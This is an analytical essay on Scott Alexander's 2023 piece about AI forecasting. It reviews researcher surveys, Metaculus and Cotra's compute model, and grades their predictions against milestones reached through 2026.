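# Scott Alexander's "Through a Glass Darkly": how well have AI forecasts held up?

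## What the essay asks and what it concludes

In the 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asks how well people have forecast the progress of artificial intelligence. The essay appeared in the third issue of Asterisk, a magazine with roots in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. Many people in the movement worry about advanced AI. Alexander examines three ways of forecasting AI and finds all of them weak. He still concludes that society should plan for AI that can do anything humans can do, which he calls transformative AI, to arrive within 10 to 40 years.

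ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in late 2022, prompted the essay. Journalists described the chatbot as a shock, and Alexander wondered whether it had shocked researchers too. He could check using a 2016 survey by the researcher Katja Grace, in which 352 AI scientists predicted when machines would manage a long list of tasks. Alexander had discussed their answers in a blog post, *SSC Journal Club* (2017). *"Through A Glass Darkly" In Asterisk Magazine*, his announcement of the new essay, describes it as a summary of attempts to forecast AI that includes a five-year check on Grace's survey.

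In the preface to Asterisk's *03: AI*, the editors recall that in January 2023 they expected to have trouble persuading outsiders to take the risks of AI seriously. By the time the issue went to press, *Time* had put the subject on its cover and the British prime minister had called AI an existential risk.

The first method in the essay is Grace's survey of people who build AI, which she repeated in 2022. The second is Metaculus, a website with a permanent forecasting tournament, which asks people who are good at forecasting and gives more weight to those with better records. The third is a model by Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy. It compares the computing power needed to train transformative AI, estimated from biology, with the computing power that developers will be able to afford. Open Philanthropy commissioned Cotra's forecast and also gave a grant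 to Asterisk, the magazine that published the essay, but Alexander still criticizes the forecast. He assesses these methods rather than famous individual forecasters such as Hans Moravec or Ray Kurzweil.

### Grading a forecast before the event

AI forecasts usually give a single year, the median date. For one forecaster, this is the year by which she thinks there is a 50% chance the event will have happened; for a group, it is the middle answer. If five researchers name 2030, 2035, 2045, 2070 and 2150, the group's median date is 2045, and it would still be 2045 if the last had said 3000. A median date is hard to prove wrong, because someone whose median for transformative AI is 2045 already thinks there is a 50% chance it will arrive earlier. Its arrival in 2030 would not prove her wrong.

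A batch of forecasts is easier to judge than a single one. Forecasts are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that events given a 70% chance happen about seven times in ten. Calibration alone is a modest achievement, since a weather forecaster can be calibrated but useless by giving the yearly average chance of rain every day.

A forecaster also gets a better Brier score by telling likely events from unlikely ones. The score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to one event, 60% to another and 20% to a third, and only the 90% event happens. The gaps are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, their squares are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.04, and the average is about 0.14. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25.

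None of this works for transformative AI, a single event that had not happened when Alexander was writing. He instead looks at whether the same forecasters were right about nearer-term events, whether their answers agree with one another, and how far their main predicted date has moved.

Accuracy on nearer events is the most natural of these. Patrick Levermore (2023), who graded the 2016 survey for Grace's research group, AI Impacts, called it "somewhat informative" about how accurate researchers' views are in general. That seems about right, because a researcher may know what laboratories will manage in the next five years and have no idea about the next forty. Readers of Astral Codex Ten also spotted a bias in grading early. If experts expect AI to manage a task in 2026, a grader in 2023 can already see whether it happened earlier than expected, but not whether it will happen later. Early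 grades therefore tend to make forecasters look more cautious than they were.

Forecasts can be checked for consistency before the outcome is known. If two wordings of the same question get different answers, at least one answer is wrong. In Grace's 2016 survey, two wordings of the question about human-level AI produced median dates 77 years apart. That inconsistency is damaging if the two wordings really mean the same thing. Consistent answers would prove very little, since a person who answers "2100" to every version of the question is perfectly consistent.

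The stability of the headline date is harder to interpret. A forecaster whose date stays the same may have been right all along or may have learned nothing. Alexander had hoped that an explicit model like Cotra's would keep year-to-year buzz from swaying the forecast, and he is disappointed that her date moved too. But some of the news between 2020 and 2023 was real evidence, and good forecasters change their forecasts in response to evidence. They should not, however, change them in a direction they could have foreseen. If they expect to give transformative AI by 2050 a higher probability next year, they should do so now. Alexander describes the Metaculus date roughly as plunging, drifting most of the way back for no clear reason and plunging again, which is a bad sign by that standard.

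A forecast can be sound even if its predicted date gets a year later every year, as one reader of Astral Codex Ten explained. To illustrate, suppose that transformative AI will follow ten years after some breakthrough, and that the breakthrough has a 3.4% chance of coming in any given year. The median wait for the breakthrough is then 20 years, so the median date for transformative AI is 30 years away. If a year passes without the breakthrough, the median wait is still 20 years, and the predicted date moves a year later. When the breakthrough comes, the forecast immediately drops to ten years. The forecaster would look evasive for decades and then panicky without having made a mistake.

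Alexander judges all three forecasts poorly. He criticizes the survey for its inconsistency and misjudged milestones, Metaculus for its swings, and Cotra for moving her median date by 12 years within two years. He thinks Cotra did best in a sense, but he doesn't consider this much of a victory because it only measures how one person revised her own estimates.

### The case against "WE DON'T KNOW"

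Alexander considers whether, if the forecasts are this poor, he should replace his 5,000-word essay with "WE DON'T KNOW" in very large letters, and tentatively argues against it.

He points out that forecasts of this kind have been somewhat informative in the past. In the 2022 survey, the tasks that researchers expected AI to master soonest correlated at 0.1 to 0.2 with the tasks it did master soonest, and Metaculus forecasts beat a simple rule based on past frequencies. The correlation is weak, explaining only 1% to 4% of the variation. His point therefore depends mostly on the Metaculus record, which comes largely from questions that closed within a month or a year.

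Alexander also thinks it is easy for a forecast to be better than nothing. He asks whether AI that beats humans at everything is more likely to appear in 20 seconds or 20 years, and in 20 years or 20 millennia. Anyone with an opinion on either question is already forecasting. This is true, but it shows only that an ordinary person knows something about the date without any survey, tournament or model. Alexander needs to show that the surveys, the tournament and the model add to what that person knows.

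Alexander relies here on agreement among the three methods. They all put transformative AI roughly 10 to 40 years away, with the arguable exception of one wording in Grace's survey, and all had moved to earlier dates over the previous three years. This is in some tension with his previous point, since he has just counted changes in the forecasts against the forecasters and now treats a change they share as informative. One can reconcile the two by trusting the direction of the change but not its size. The agreement is also weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be, since everyone involved was watching the same few AI systems appear.

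His last reason is that people use an admission of ignorance to cheat. Some reason that since nobody knows AI is coming soon, it must be coming late, and others make the same mistake in the other direction. Nobody would say this outright, but Alexander thinks the mistake is hard to avoid, and he expects people to make it even with forecasts in front of them. One reader will remember that forecasters fall for hype, and so will expect AI later than the forecast, while another will remember that experts cling to the status quo, and so will expect it earlier.

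Alexander objects to both corrections because the forecasters have already thought about their biases. He knows some of the researchers in Grace's survey and some of the Metaculus forecasters, and Cotra has discussed her own possible biases at length. A reader who shifts the predicted date replaces the considered guesses of hundreds of people with a guess made on the spot.

This is the most contestable step in the essay. Alexander suggests that wording changed the survey's answers so much because many of the researchers had never thought about the question in those terms and made up an opinion as they went. People who did that had hardly corrected for their biases beforehand. Perhaps the researchers he knows are unusually careful, but then they tell us little about the median. The objection also works better against a suspected bias than against a measured one. By his count, nine of the milestones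 in the 2022 survey arrived earlier than the researchers expected and none arrived later. The trap in early grading can hardly explain all of that imbalance, since some of the nine had already happened when the researchers gave their dates. A reader who makes the survey's dates earlier on this evidence is using a track record, as Alexander says he wants people to do.

### The 10-to-40-year range

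The range, counted from 2023, is 2033 to 2063. Alexander calls it "our canonical best guess" and wants civilization to operate on it, with a wide margin for error on both sides. He does not derive the endpoints, but one can see roughly where they come from. In 2022, Metaculus forecasters expected AI to pass two fairly demanding tests of general AI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. They expected AI that beats humans at everything to follow one to five years later. Cotra's median was 2040, and the researchers' main answer fell in the 2050s.

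The range is a spread of median dates, not an interval that probably contains the event. A forecaster with a median of 2040 gives even odds to a later date, and may give a fair chance to one before 2033 or after 2063. Alexander attaches no probability to the range, so nobody can compute a Brier score for it. An arrival in 2030 would fall outside the range but inside its margin for error.

One Astral Codex Ten reader asked how "10 to 40 years with significant error bars" differs in practice from simply not knowing. Another replied that people tend to hear "we don't know" as "no". Nobody knows whether aliens will enslave us within our lifetimes, and in the 1960s nobody knew whether a nuclear war would end civilization, but only the uncertainty about nuclear war is a reason to act. Giving a range for transformative AI puts it in the same group as nuclear war. A third reader said the difference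 was one of tone, since people can say "we don't know" with a shrug or with a furrowed brow.

These replies defend the range as a way of getting people's attention, but it is also informative. Someone who was 25 in 2023 will be 35 in 2033 and 65 in 2063, so the range, unlike "we don't know", places transformative AI within that person's working life. Asterisk's editors reach nearly the same conclusion more simply. They think people are poor at predicting technology more than a few years out, but they extend current trends anyway and conclude that AI will match or exceed human abilities "within our lifetimes". It is fair to wonder how much the three methods add to a forecast this broad.

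### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Alexander had warned about one-sided uncertainty earlier in 2023. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he gave a name to the argument that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He wrote that people had used this argument for years about when advanced AI would arrive, and that sometimes when you have no idea when something will happen, it happens soon.

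Alexander was responding to the economist and blogger Tyler Cowen. Cowen had argued that nobody at the start of the printing press or of fossil fuels foresaw what they would bring, that human extinction through AI is one distant possibility among many, and that we should go ahead with AI. Cowen did not quite say that all would be well, and Alexander admits he had trouble finding the strongest version of the case, so he considers three versions and objects to each. The first is that inventions have a low base rate of killing everyone. Alexander replies that more intelligent successor species have a high one, and that Cowen gives no reason to use one rate over the other. The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, but Alexander sees no reason to think they are equally likely. The third is that a danger counts as zero until someone proves it. Alexander points out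 that doctors reasoned this way early in 2020 about whether the new coronavirus could spread between people, and they were wrong.

Alexander adds his own rule: if you are totally uncertain about a statement, give it a 50% probability. As stated, this rule can't be right for dates. A person with no idea when transformative AI will come would have to give 50% to its arrival by 2040 and 50% to its arrival by 2060, which leaves no chance that it arrives in the twenty years between. Spreading the probability over the years requires some view, however weak, about when it will arrive. This is a problem for the rule, but it supports the essay's claim that nobody can do without a forecast.

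He came back to the fallacy in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review of Cotra's model. He complained that critics had noticed the model might be wrong and taken this as permission to believe that everything was normal, when it could equally have been wrong in the other direction. By then he no longer found her original date in the 2050s plausible, and he put current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half of the respondents, many of them junior AI professionals, expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, three years before the range in *Through a Glass Darkly* begins.

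In 2023, Alexander had wanted a whole civilization to plan around a forecast, but he now recommended treating forecasts lightly, as small updates that turn near-total uncertainty into partial uncertainty.

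## Surveys of AI researchers

In May and June 2016, Katja Grace and four colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They contacted 1,634 people, and the 352 who replied gave estimated dates for human-level AI and for 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving theorems. Grace's team reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

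A milestone counts as reached once one of the best-funded laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to. Each researcher saw four randomly chosen milestones. Half gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success, and the other half gave the chance of success within 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) has the full wording and the median answers to both versions of the question.

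Alexander compared the 50% dates from the first version with when AI had reached each milestone, and decided that the researchers had got it "just right". By his count, AI was ahead of their dates on six milestones and behind on six. By 2023 it had missed only one of their 90% dates, for the video game Angry Birds. The forecast for a high-school history essay impressed him most. The researchers' median date was 2023, the year he judged that AI could write one worth a high grade.

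That success depends on which version of the question one uses. Researchers who answered in probabilities gave the same essay only a 25% chance within ten years, and 50% within twenty. Each of the 352 researchers considered only four milestones, so about 44 considered any one of them, with about 22 answering each version. The choice of version affects the whole list. Alexander's column dates 28 of the 32 milestones to 2026 or earlier, but when Grace's team averaged everyone's answers, only 20 fell within ten years.

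### The 2022 repeat

Grace ran the survey again in the summer of 2022, asking the same questions of researchers who had published at the same two conferences. About 740 people replied, 45 of whom had also answered in 2016. She kept every milestone, even those AI had already reached, to keep the two surveys the same.

The new respondents gave future dates for some things AI had already done. Their median date for AI good enough to win the World Series of Poker was 2027, but a program called Pluribus had beaten poker champions in 2019. They expected AI to write simple Python code and to group unfamiliar images into classes in 2025, but Alexander dates both to 2021.

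Alexander considered whether the questions about already solved problems were unfair trick questions, since a respondent who finds one on such a list may assume she has misread it. ChatGPT allowed a check because it came out a few months after the survey and met five more milestones, which the researchers had placed four to ten years away.

Alexander called the 2022 survey's forecasts a failure, with AI reaching nine milestones earlier than predicted and none overdue. The lack of overdue milestones is uninformative because the earliest median date in the survey was 2024, so AI could not yet have missed any. The evidence against these respondents is the poker and ChatGPT cases.

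The table compares the median dates for ten milestones with what has happened since.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | Reached in 2019 |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Open in 2023; now undecided |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2021–22 | 2027 | Open in 2023; now undecided |
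| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | Reached in 2023 |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | Reached in 2021 (disputed) |
| Transcribe accented speech | 2026 | 2027 | Reached in 2022 (Alexander's tables disagree) |
| Beat game testers at all Atari games | 2026 | 2027 | Arguably reached in 2020 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | 2026 | 2032 | Undecided |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 2027 | Reached in 2025 |
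| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2037 | Reached by 2026, in Alexander's wording |

### Checking the grades

Alexander's own table for 2016 shows six milestones ahead of their dates and eight behind, not six. That split still shows no strong bias in either direction. AI learned to group images half a year late, and to sort long lists and answer simple factual questions a year late. The other five, which were phone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, laundry and learning Atari games quickly, were overdue when he wrote.

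More awkwardly, Alexander's tables contradict each other. In the 2016 table, AI has already built a 3D scene from a video and transcribed accented speech, but in the 2022 table it has done neither. If AI had done both, the 2022 respondents predicted eleven milestones too late rather than nine. If it had done neither, the 2016 count becomes four ahead and eight behind, which looks less like "just right".

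Levermore graded the 2016 survey in early 2023 and found that AI had reached ten milestones, compared with about nine implied by the researchers' answers. He gave the researchers a Brier score of 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Stretching or shrinking all their predicted times to the milestones by a factor of 1.5 worsened the score to about 0.27 and 0.29. The researchers therefore had the overall pace about right.

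A score of 0.21 is still modest. Someone who gave every milestone the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, but only by knowing in advance that 31% of them would come true. Levermore acknowledges that his method was also hard on the researchers. He rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability on the form, so a milestone with a 10% date of 2021 and a 50% date of 2026 counted as 10%. AI reached six of the milestones he rounded down to 10%, and they account for about 70% of the total penalty.

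Alexander was preparing his own grades at the time, and the two compared notes online. Levermore had counted the StarCraft milestone as reached until Alexander pointed out that DeepMind's AlphaStar beat 99.8% of players but not the champions. Levermore accepted that AI could explain its moves in a game after Alexander described a chess match in which ChatGPT explained its play until it started making impossible moves. Alexander conceded that AI had reached the transcription milestone, because the survey only requires the accuracy of a typical human.

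Levermore had found no history essay by a chatbot that earned high marks by his cut-off in February 2023, though he later agreed that Microsoft's Bing chatbot could write one. The essay is the only difference between his ten milestones and the eleven in Alexander's first table. Levermore estimated that counting it would have worsened the Brier score to 0.24, so this one doubtful milestone would remove most of the researchers' lead over a coin flip. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts disputed the Python milestone. The survey allows the system only a description of a sorted list and some examples, but language models have seen sorting programs in their training data.

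A forecaster can get the overall pace right without knowing which tasks will come first. To test whether the researchers knew the order, Levermore randomly shuffled their forecasts among the milestones. The shuffled forecasts scored 0.31, and he took the gap between that and the real score as slight evidence that the researchers did know. But he shuffled them only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. The real forecasts beat that average, but not by enough to rule out luck.

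The evidence from 2022, the correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 that Alexander cites in his closing argument, is weaker still. With 32 milestones, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 before statisticians would normally rule out chance. For a correlation of 0.15, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the researchers may have had some idea of the order or none at all.

### The forecasts that are now due

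The best objection from Alexander's readers was that he had graded the forecasts too soon, before the later milestones could be missed. Fifteen of the 32 milestones had a median date of 2026. Alexander counted six of these as reached and left nine open, so the forecasts he found balanced in 2023 might have proved over-optimistic once 2026 came.

One of the nine was arguably complete before Alexander wrote. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human scores on all 57 games in the usual Atari test set. But the survey's wording was "all Atari games", and there are hundreds, so a strict grader could mark it incomplete.

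The other eight are best left undecided until someone tests AI against the survey's exact wording. They are:

- translating a new language from subtitled films
- reading aloud like a voice actor
- playing an unfamiliar computer game after ten minutes' practice
- winning a 5 km race on two legs
- assembling any Lego set
- composing a Top 40 song
- imitating a particular singer
- working out the physical laws of a virtual world

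The readers' objection was sound, but it does not overturn Alexander's verdict on these fifteen forecasts. If the median dates were well calibrated, AI should have reached seven or eight of the milestones by 2026. It had already reached six by 2022, or seven counting Atari. The researchers' ten-year forecasts were therefore about right even if AI has failed at all eight undecided tasks, and too cautious if it has managed several.

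The 2016 respondents did much worse on mathematics. They predicted that AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam, a hard contest for university students, in 2051. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human scored 90.

The surveyed researchers gave 2066 as the date when AI would prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. That meets the milestone as Alexander worded it, forty years early. The survey's full wording also requires the AI to come up with the theorems, but mathematicians had posed this problem.

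The 2022 respondents, whom Alexander judged harshly, came far closer than the 2016 respondents on both the Putnam and theorem forecasts. They missed the Putnam date by two years, compared with 26 for the 2016 survey, and expected AI to prove theorems in 2037. The 2016 survey looks more accurate than the 2022 one on tasks that AI mastered by early 2023, but less accurate on these two, which matter most for AI doing research.

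The Angry Birds milestone is hard to grade because the survey asks whether a top laboratory could succeed within a year if it chose to. Alexander joked that godlike machines of the future would still be unable to beat humans at the game. His readers suspected that no major laboratory had tried, since DeepMind had moved on from games to proteins. The milestone may therefore have been feasible for years without anyone reaching it. The same doubt applies to StarCraft, where DeepMind had deliberately limited AlphaStar's speed.

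### How the wording changes the date

Grace asked about human-level AI in two ways. Some researchers estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when full automation of labor would arrive, meaning that machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Alexander gives the median answers as 2061 for HLMI and 2138 for full automation, and treats the gap as a framing effect, a difference caused only by wording.

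Grace's team calculated these dates by fitting a smooth probability curve to each researcher's three answers, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average reached 50%. Among researchers who answered in years, the ordinary medians were 40 years for HLMI and 90 years for full automation, or 2056 and 2106, a gap of 50 years rather than 77. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both involve judgement calls.

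Researchers still forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) much earlier than the automation of all jobs. As AI Impacts notes, machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job, so HLMI should not come first. The median researcher even expected HLMI ten years before machines could replace AI researchers.

The wording may not explain the whole difference. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents also had to consider four specific jobs and name one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate probably leads people to give a later date.

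Forecasts also depend on whether researchers answer in years or in probabilities. In 2016 the median researcher who answered in years gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years, while the median for those who answered in probabilities was 30% over the same period. Here both groups were forecasting the same event, so the difference is a true framing effect. This supports Alexander's suspicion that many respondents had no settled view and made one up on the spot.

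### Platt's Law

Alexander explains the contrast between the 2016 and 2022 surveys by arguing that researchers pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, rather than a particular date. Suppose they say "about six years" whenever a problem seems hard but solvable. They will name 2022 if asked in 2016, and 2028 if asked in 2022. If AI then solves the problem in 2023, the 2016 group looks prescient and the 2022 group looks foolish, although both guessed in the same way.

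He connects this with Platt's Law, the observation that forecasts tend to place human-level AI about 30 years away, named after the science-fiction writer Charles Platt. In a 1993 essay, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within 30 years. He acknowledged Platt's point that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the past 30 years. To avoid the same charge, Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

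Alexander tested the idea by comparing the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later. It would not have moved if researchers had kept to their original dates, and would have moved six years if they had kept predicting the same number of years' wait.

In 2016, fifteen of the 32 median dates were exactly ten years away, and in 2022 sixteen were exactly five years away. Researchers seem to like round numbers, which fits Alexander's suspicion, but they also switched to a smaller one as AI improved.

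The dates for human-level AI fit the law badly. Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date moved from 2061 to 2060, so the distance shrank from 45 years to 38. The date for full automation moved 28 years further into the future, far more than the law predicts. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) resurveyed the 2016 respondents in 2019 and could match 49 people's answers across the two surveys. This group's HLMI date had moved from 2062 to 2076 in just over three years, though with so few people the change was not statistically significant.

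A consistent forecaster waiting for an unpredictable breakthrough would always predict that it is the same number of years away, so this pattern would not prove that forecasters were guessing.

Another reader instead attributed the poor answers in 2022 to the field having grown too large for researchers to follow. NeurIPS published roughly 600 papers in 2016 and 2,700 in 2022. A researcher who could follow the main developments across the conference in 2016 could follow only a specialty by 2022. This could explain why respondents did not know that AI had already mastered poker. It doesn't explain why they were so far off on the milestones that ChatGPT was about to reach, since nobody had seen those happen yet.

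### The 2023 survey and after

Grace and a larger team repeated the survey in October 2023, after the essay appeared. They wrote to authors from six publication venues and offered $50 for taking part. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%.

The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in little more than a year, after shifting by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The date for full automation moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. The new venues do not seem to be the cause, since Grace and colleagues found that researchers who published in them held similar opinions to those who published in NeurIPS and ICML.

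ChatGPT's release between the two surveys was a big surprise that could justify a big revision. Yet the dates for the 32 milestones moved only one year earlier on average, and eleven of them moved later. Respondents may have changed their general impression of AI more than their view of particular tasks, although the tasks that delay HLMI may be missing from the list. The answers also still depended on the wording of the question. Researchers who answered in years expected HLMI in 17 years, and those who answered in probabilities expected it in 34.

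A forum user asked about newer surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), and Grace replied that results from 2024 "should be out soon". No results from a later round had appeared by January 2026, when the newest survey item on the AI Impacts blog was an explanation of its methods.

Other surveys have continued to find wide disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 panel in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, by 2040. A quarter put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

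## The Metaculus forecasting tournament

People who build AI may know the field well and still be poor at forecasting it, so Alexander turns to people who practise forecasting. On Metaculus, anyone can register and predict the answers to several thousand questions, most of which close within a month or a year. Once an answer is known, the site awards or deducts points based on how well each forecaster did compared with the others.

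Metaculus combines individual forecasts in two ways. The community prediction is the median forecast, with recent forecasts counting for more. For the Metaculus prediction, the site gives more weight to people with better records, then moves the result further from 50% to correct for common human biases. Alexander describes only the Metaculus prediction, but the dates the site displays for general AI are community predictions, which don't weight forecasters by their records.

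Some Metaculus users are superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. They earned those records mainly on political and economic questions with short deadlines, so their skill may not carry over to questions about AI.

### The comparison with a simple rule

Alexander's evidence that Metaculus works comes from Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*, who compared the site's record with Laplace's rule of succession. The rule estimates the chance of a "yes" from how earlier questions turned out:

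probability of yes = (1 + earlier questions that resolved yes) / (2 + all earlier questions that resolved)

If ten earlier questions have resolved, three of them "yes", the rule gives (1 + 3) / (2 + 10), or 33%. With no earlier questions, it gives 50%. Grilo applied the rule to each yes-or-no question, using earlier questions from the same categories, and calculated Brier scores, where lower is better.

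| | Laplace's rule | Community prediction | Metaculus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI questions | 0.248 | 0.210 | 0.160 |
| All questions | 0.247 | 0.127 | 0.122 |

The Metaculus prediction beat the rule by 0.088 on AI questions and 0.125 on all questions. Alexander misplaces the decimal point and gives these differences as 0.88 and 1.25. A difference of 1.25 is impossible because Brier scores range from 0 to 1.

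Alexander also writes that the improvement on AI questions was "only about half as big" as the general one. It was about 70% as big by both his figures and the correct ones. The community prediction did worse, beating the rule by 0.038 on AI questions and 0.120 overall, so its improvement on AI was about a third of its overall improvement. Weighting forecasters by their track records helped a great deal on AI questions but hardly at all on others, which is a reason to be wary of the unweighted dates for general AI.

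Laplace's rule was also easy to beat, since it did no better than answering 50% every time. About 34% of all the questions resolved "yes", and someone who knew this in advance and always answered 34% would have scored 0.224. To show what the scores mean, Grilo calculated that a forecaster who gave 60% to everything that happened and 40% to everything that didn't would score 0.160. The equivalent figures for the community prediction on AI are 54% and 46%.

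### Were the AI forecasts near chance?

In a March 2023 forum discussion, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, one commenter wrote that Metaculus's forecasts about general AI were no more reliable than chance. Another asked what "chance" meant, since spreading the probability evenly over all future years would obviously be less reliable.

Three Metaculus staff members responded to a similar criticism that year by analysing the site's whole record on AI questions. Critics had called its yes-or-no AI forecasts "near chance" based on a Brier score of 0.237 on a small subset of the questions. On all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, the community prediction scored 0.207 and the Metaculus prediction scored 0.182.

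The second figure is worse than Grilo's 0.160, but it matches the score Grilo lists for forecasts made a tenth of the way through a question's life. Alexander wrote that the improvement on AI was about half the general one. That would be correct with 0.182, but he used the other figure.

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets poor Brier scores on hard questions. If an event has a 30% chance and she says 30%, her squared error is 0.49 if it happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. Her expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, slightly worse than the community's 0.207. In general, a calibrated forecast of probability p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%. The community's score could therefore come from errors or from questions with probabilities near 50%.

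To see how much luck could affect the score, the staff simulated the 64 questions many times, assuming the community's probabilities were exactly right. In nearly a quarter of the simulations, the community scored worse than its real score of 0.207. The real score is therefore compatible with perfect calibration, but 64 questions are too few to show that the community was well calibrated, and the staff did not claim that it was.

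Metaculus did better on 88 questions that asked for a number or a date. The staff scored these by treating each forecast as a series of yes-or-no forecasts ("will the answer be below 10? below 11?") and averaging the Brier scores. The community prediction scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the range of possible answers. The difference is very unlikely to be luck, though an even spread is another weak baseline.

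The questions also covered company funding, export bans and the popularity of research fields. The staff acknowledged that someone can be right about all of these and still be wrong about when general AI will arrive.

Short-term records can favour forecasters who underestimate rare events. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool*, imagines a world with a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year. The catastrophe takes 50 years to arrive on average, and until then people who say 0% have a better record than people who correctly say 2%. Forecasters who have learned that things usually stay the same may do well on most Metaculus questions but badly on the arrival of transformative AI.

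### The Easy and Hard questions

Alexander follows two Metaculus questions about general AI, which he calls Easy and Hard. The full text of the Easy question, which Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces, asks when a single system will be able to do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by talking to it, at the level of a contest called the Loebner Silver Prize
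- score at least 90% on a test of interpreting ambiguous sentences
- match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play

The Hard question requires an AI system to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to identify the machine. The system must also average 90% on a large set of exam questions in many subjects, with at least 75% in each, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try. Finally, it must control a robot that can assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car.

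In Alexander's slightly different summary, the machine assembles a Lego set and must explain all its choices to the judges for both questions. According to the copy of the Hard question in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the ability to explain itself is an example of what makes a system unified, not an extra test. The requirement that the system be unified is meant to rule out a bundle of separate programs.

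Neither question requires AI to do everything humans can do, though Metaculus forecasters expected AI that could to follow within one to five years.

### Did the forecasters overreact?

The Easy date began at 2055 and dropped to 2033 after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020. It then rose by about 15 years before plunging in April 2022. Commenters on Metaculus mostly credited the plunge to PaLM, a Google language model that was like GPT-3 but trained with more computing power. Its results fitted the scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more computing power. In May, DeepMind described Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm.

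Alexander thinks the forecasters overreacted to GPT-3, and again in 2022 to new papers that only confirmed what everybody already half believed. One forecaster replied that the PaLM results were predictable but still removed uncertainty. Another argued that Google could now get better AI by spending money, without any theoretical breakthrough.

A confirmed prediction can justify a large change in a forecast only if the forecaster had seriously doubted it. Suppose a forecaster gives the Easy system an 80% chance of arriving by 2035 if the scaling laws hold and 10% if they fail. If she gives the laws even odds, her chance for the system is 45%, and it rises to 80% once she learns that they hold. If she was already 90% sure of them, it rises only from 73% to 80%. So the more predictable the PaLM results were, the less they can justify the plunge in the forecast.

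The forecasters therefore made a mistake at some point, possibly before the plunge. One of the site's top 100 forecasters wrote that the community had been "wildly out of line with progress in the field beforehand". The earlier rise is hardest to defend. A forecast that depends on an unpredictable breakthrough can move a year later for every year that passes without one, but this forecast moved 15 years later in less than two years.

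Part of the movement may come from how the site collects forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, said that exciting news often prompts people to reconsider arguments they could have considered earlier. He had not updated his own forecast on one of these questions for two years when he returned to it in April and May 2022. The community prediction gives more weight to recent forecasts, so it can move when many users return at once, even if the news that brought them back was unimportant.

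### The dates since 2022

The October 2022 dates in the table come from Hadshar (2023), *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines*, and the July 2023 dates come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The later dates come from Metaculus's pages for the Easy and Hard questions.

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | 2031 |
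| Late 2024 | December 2026 | January 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

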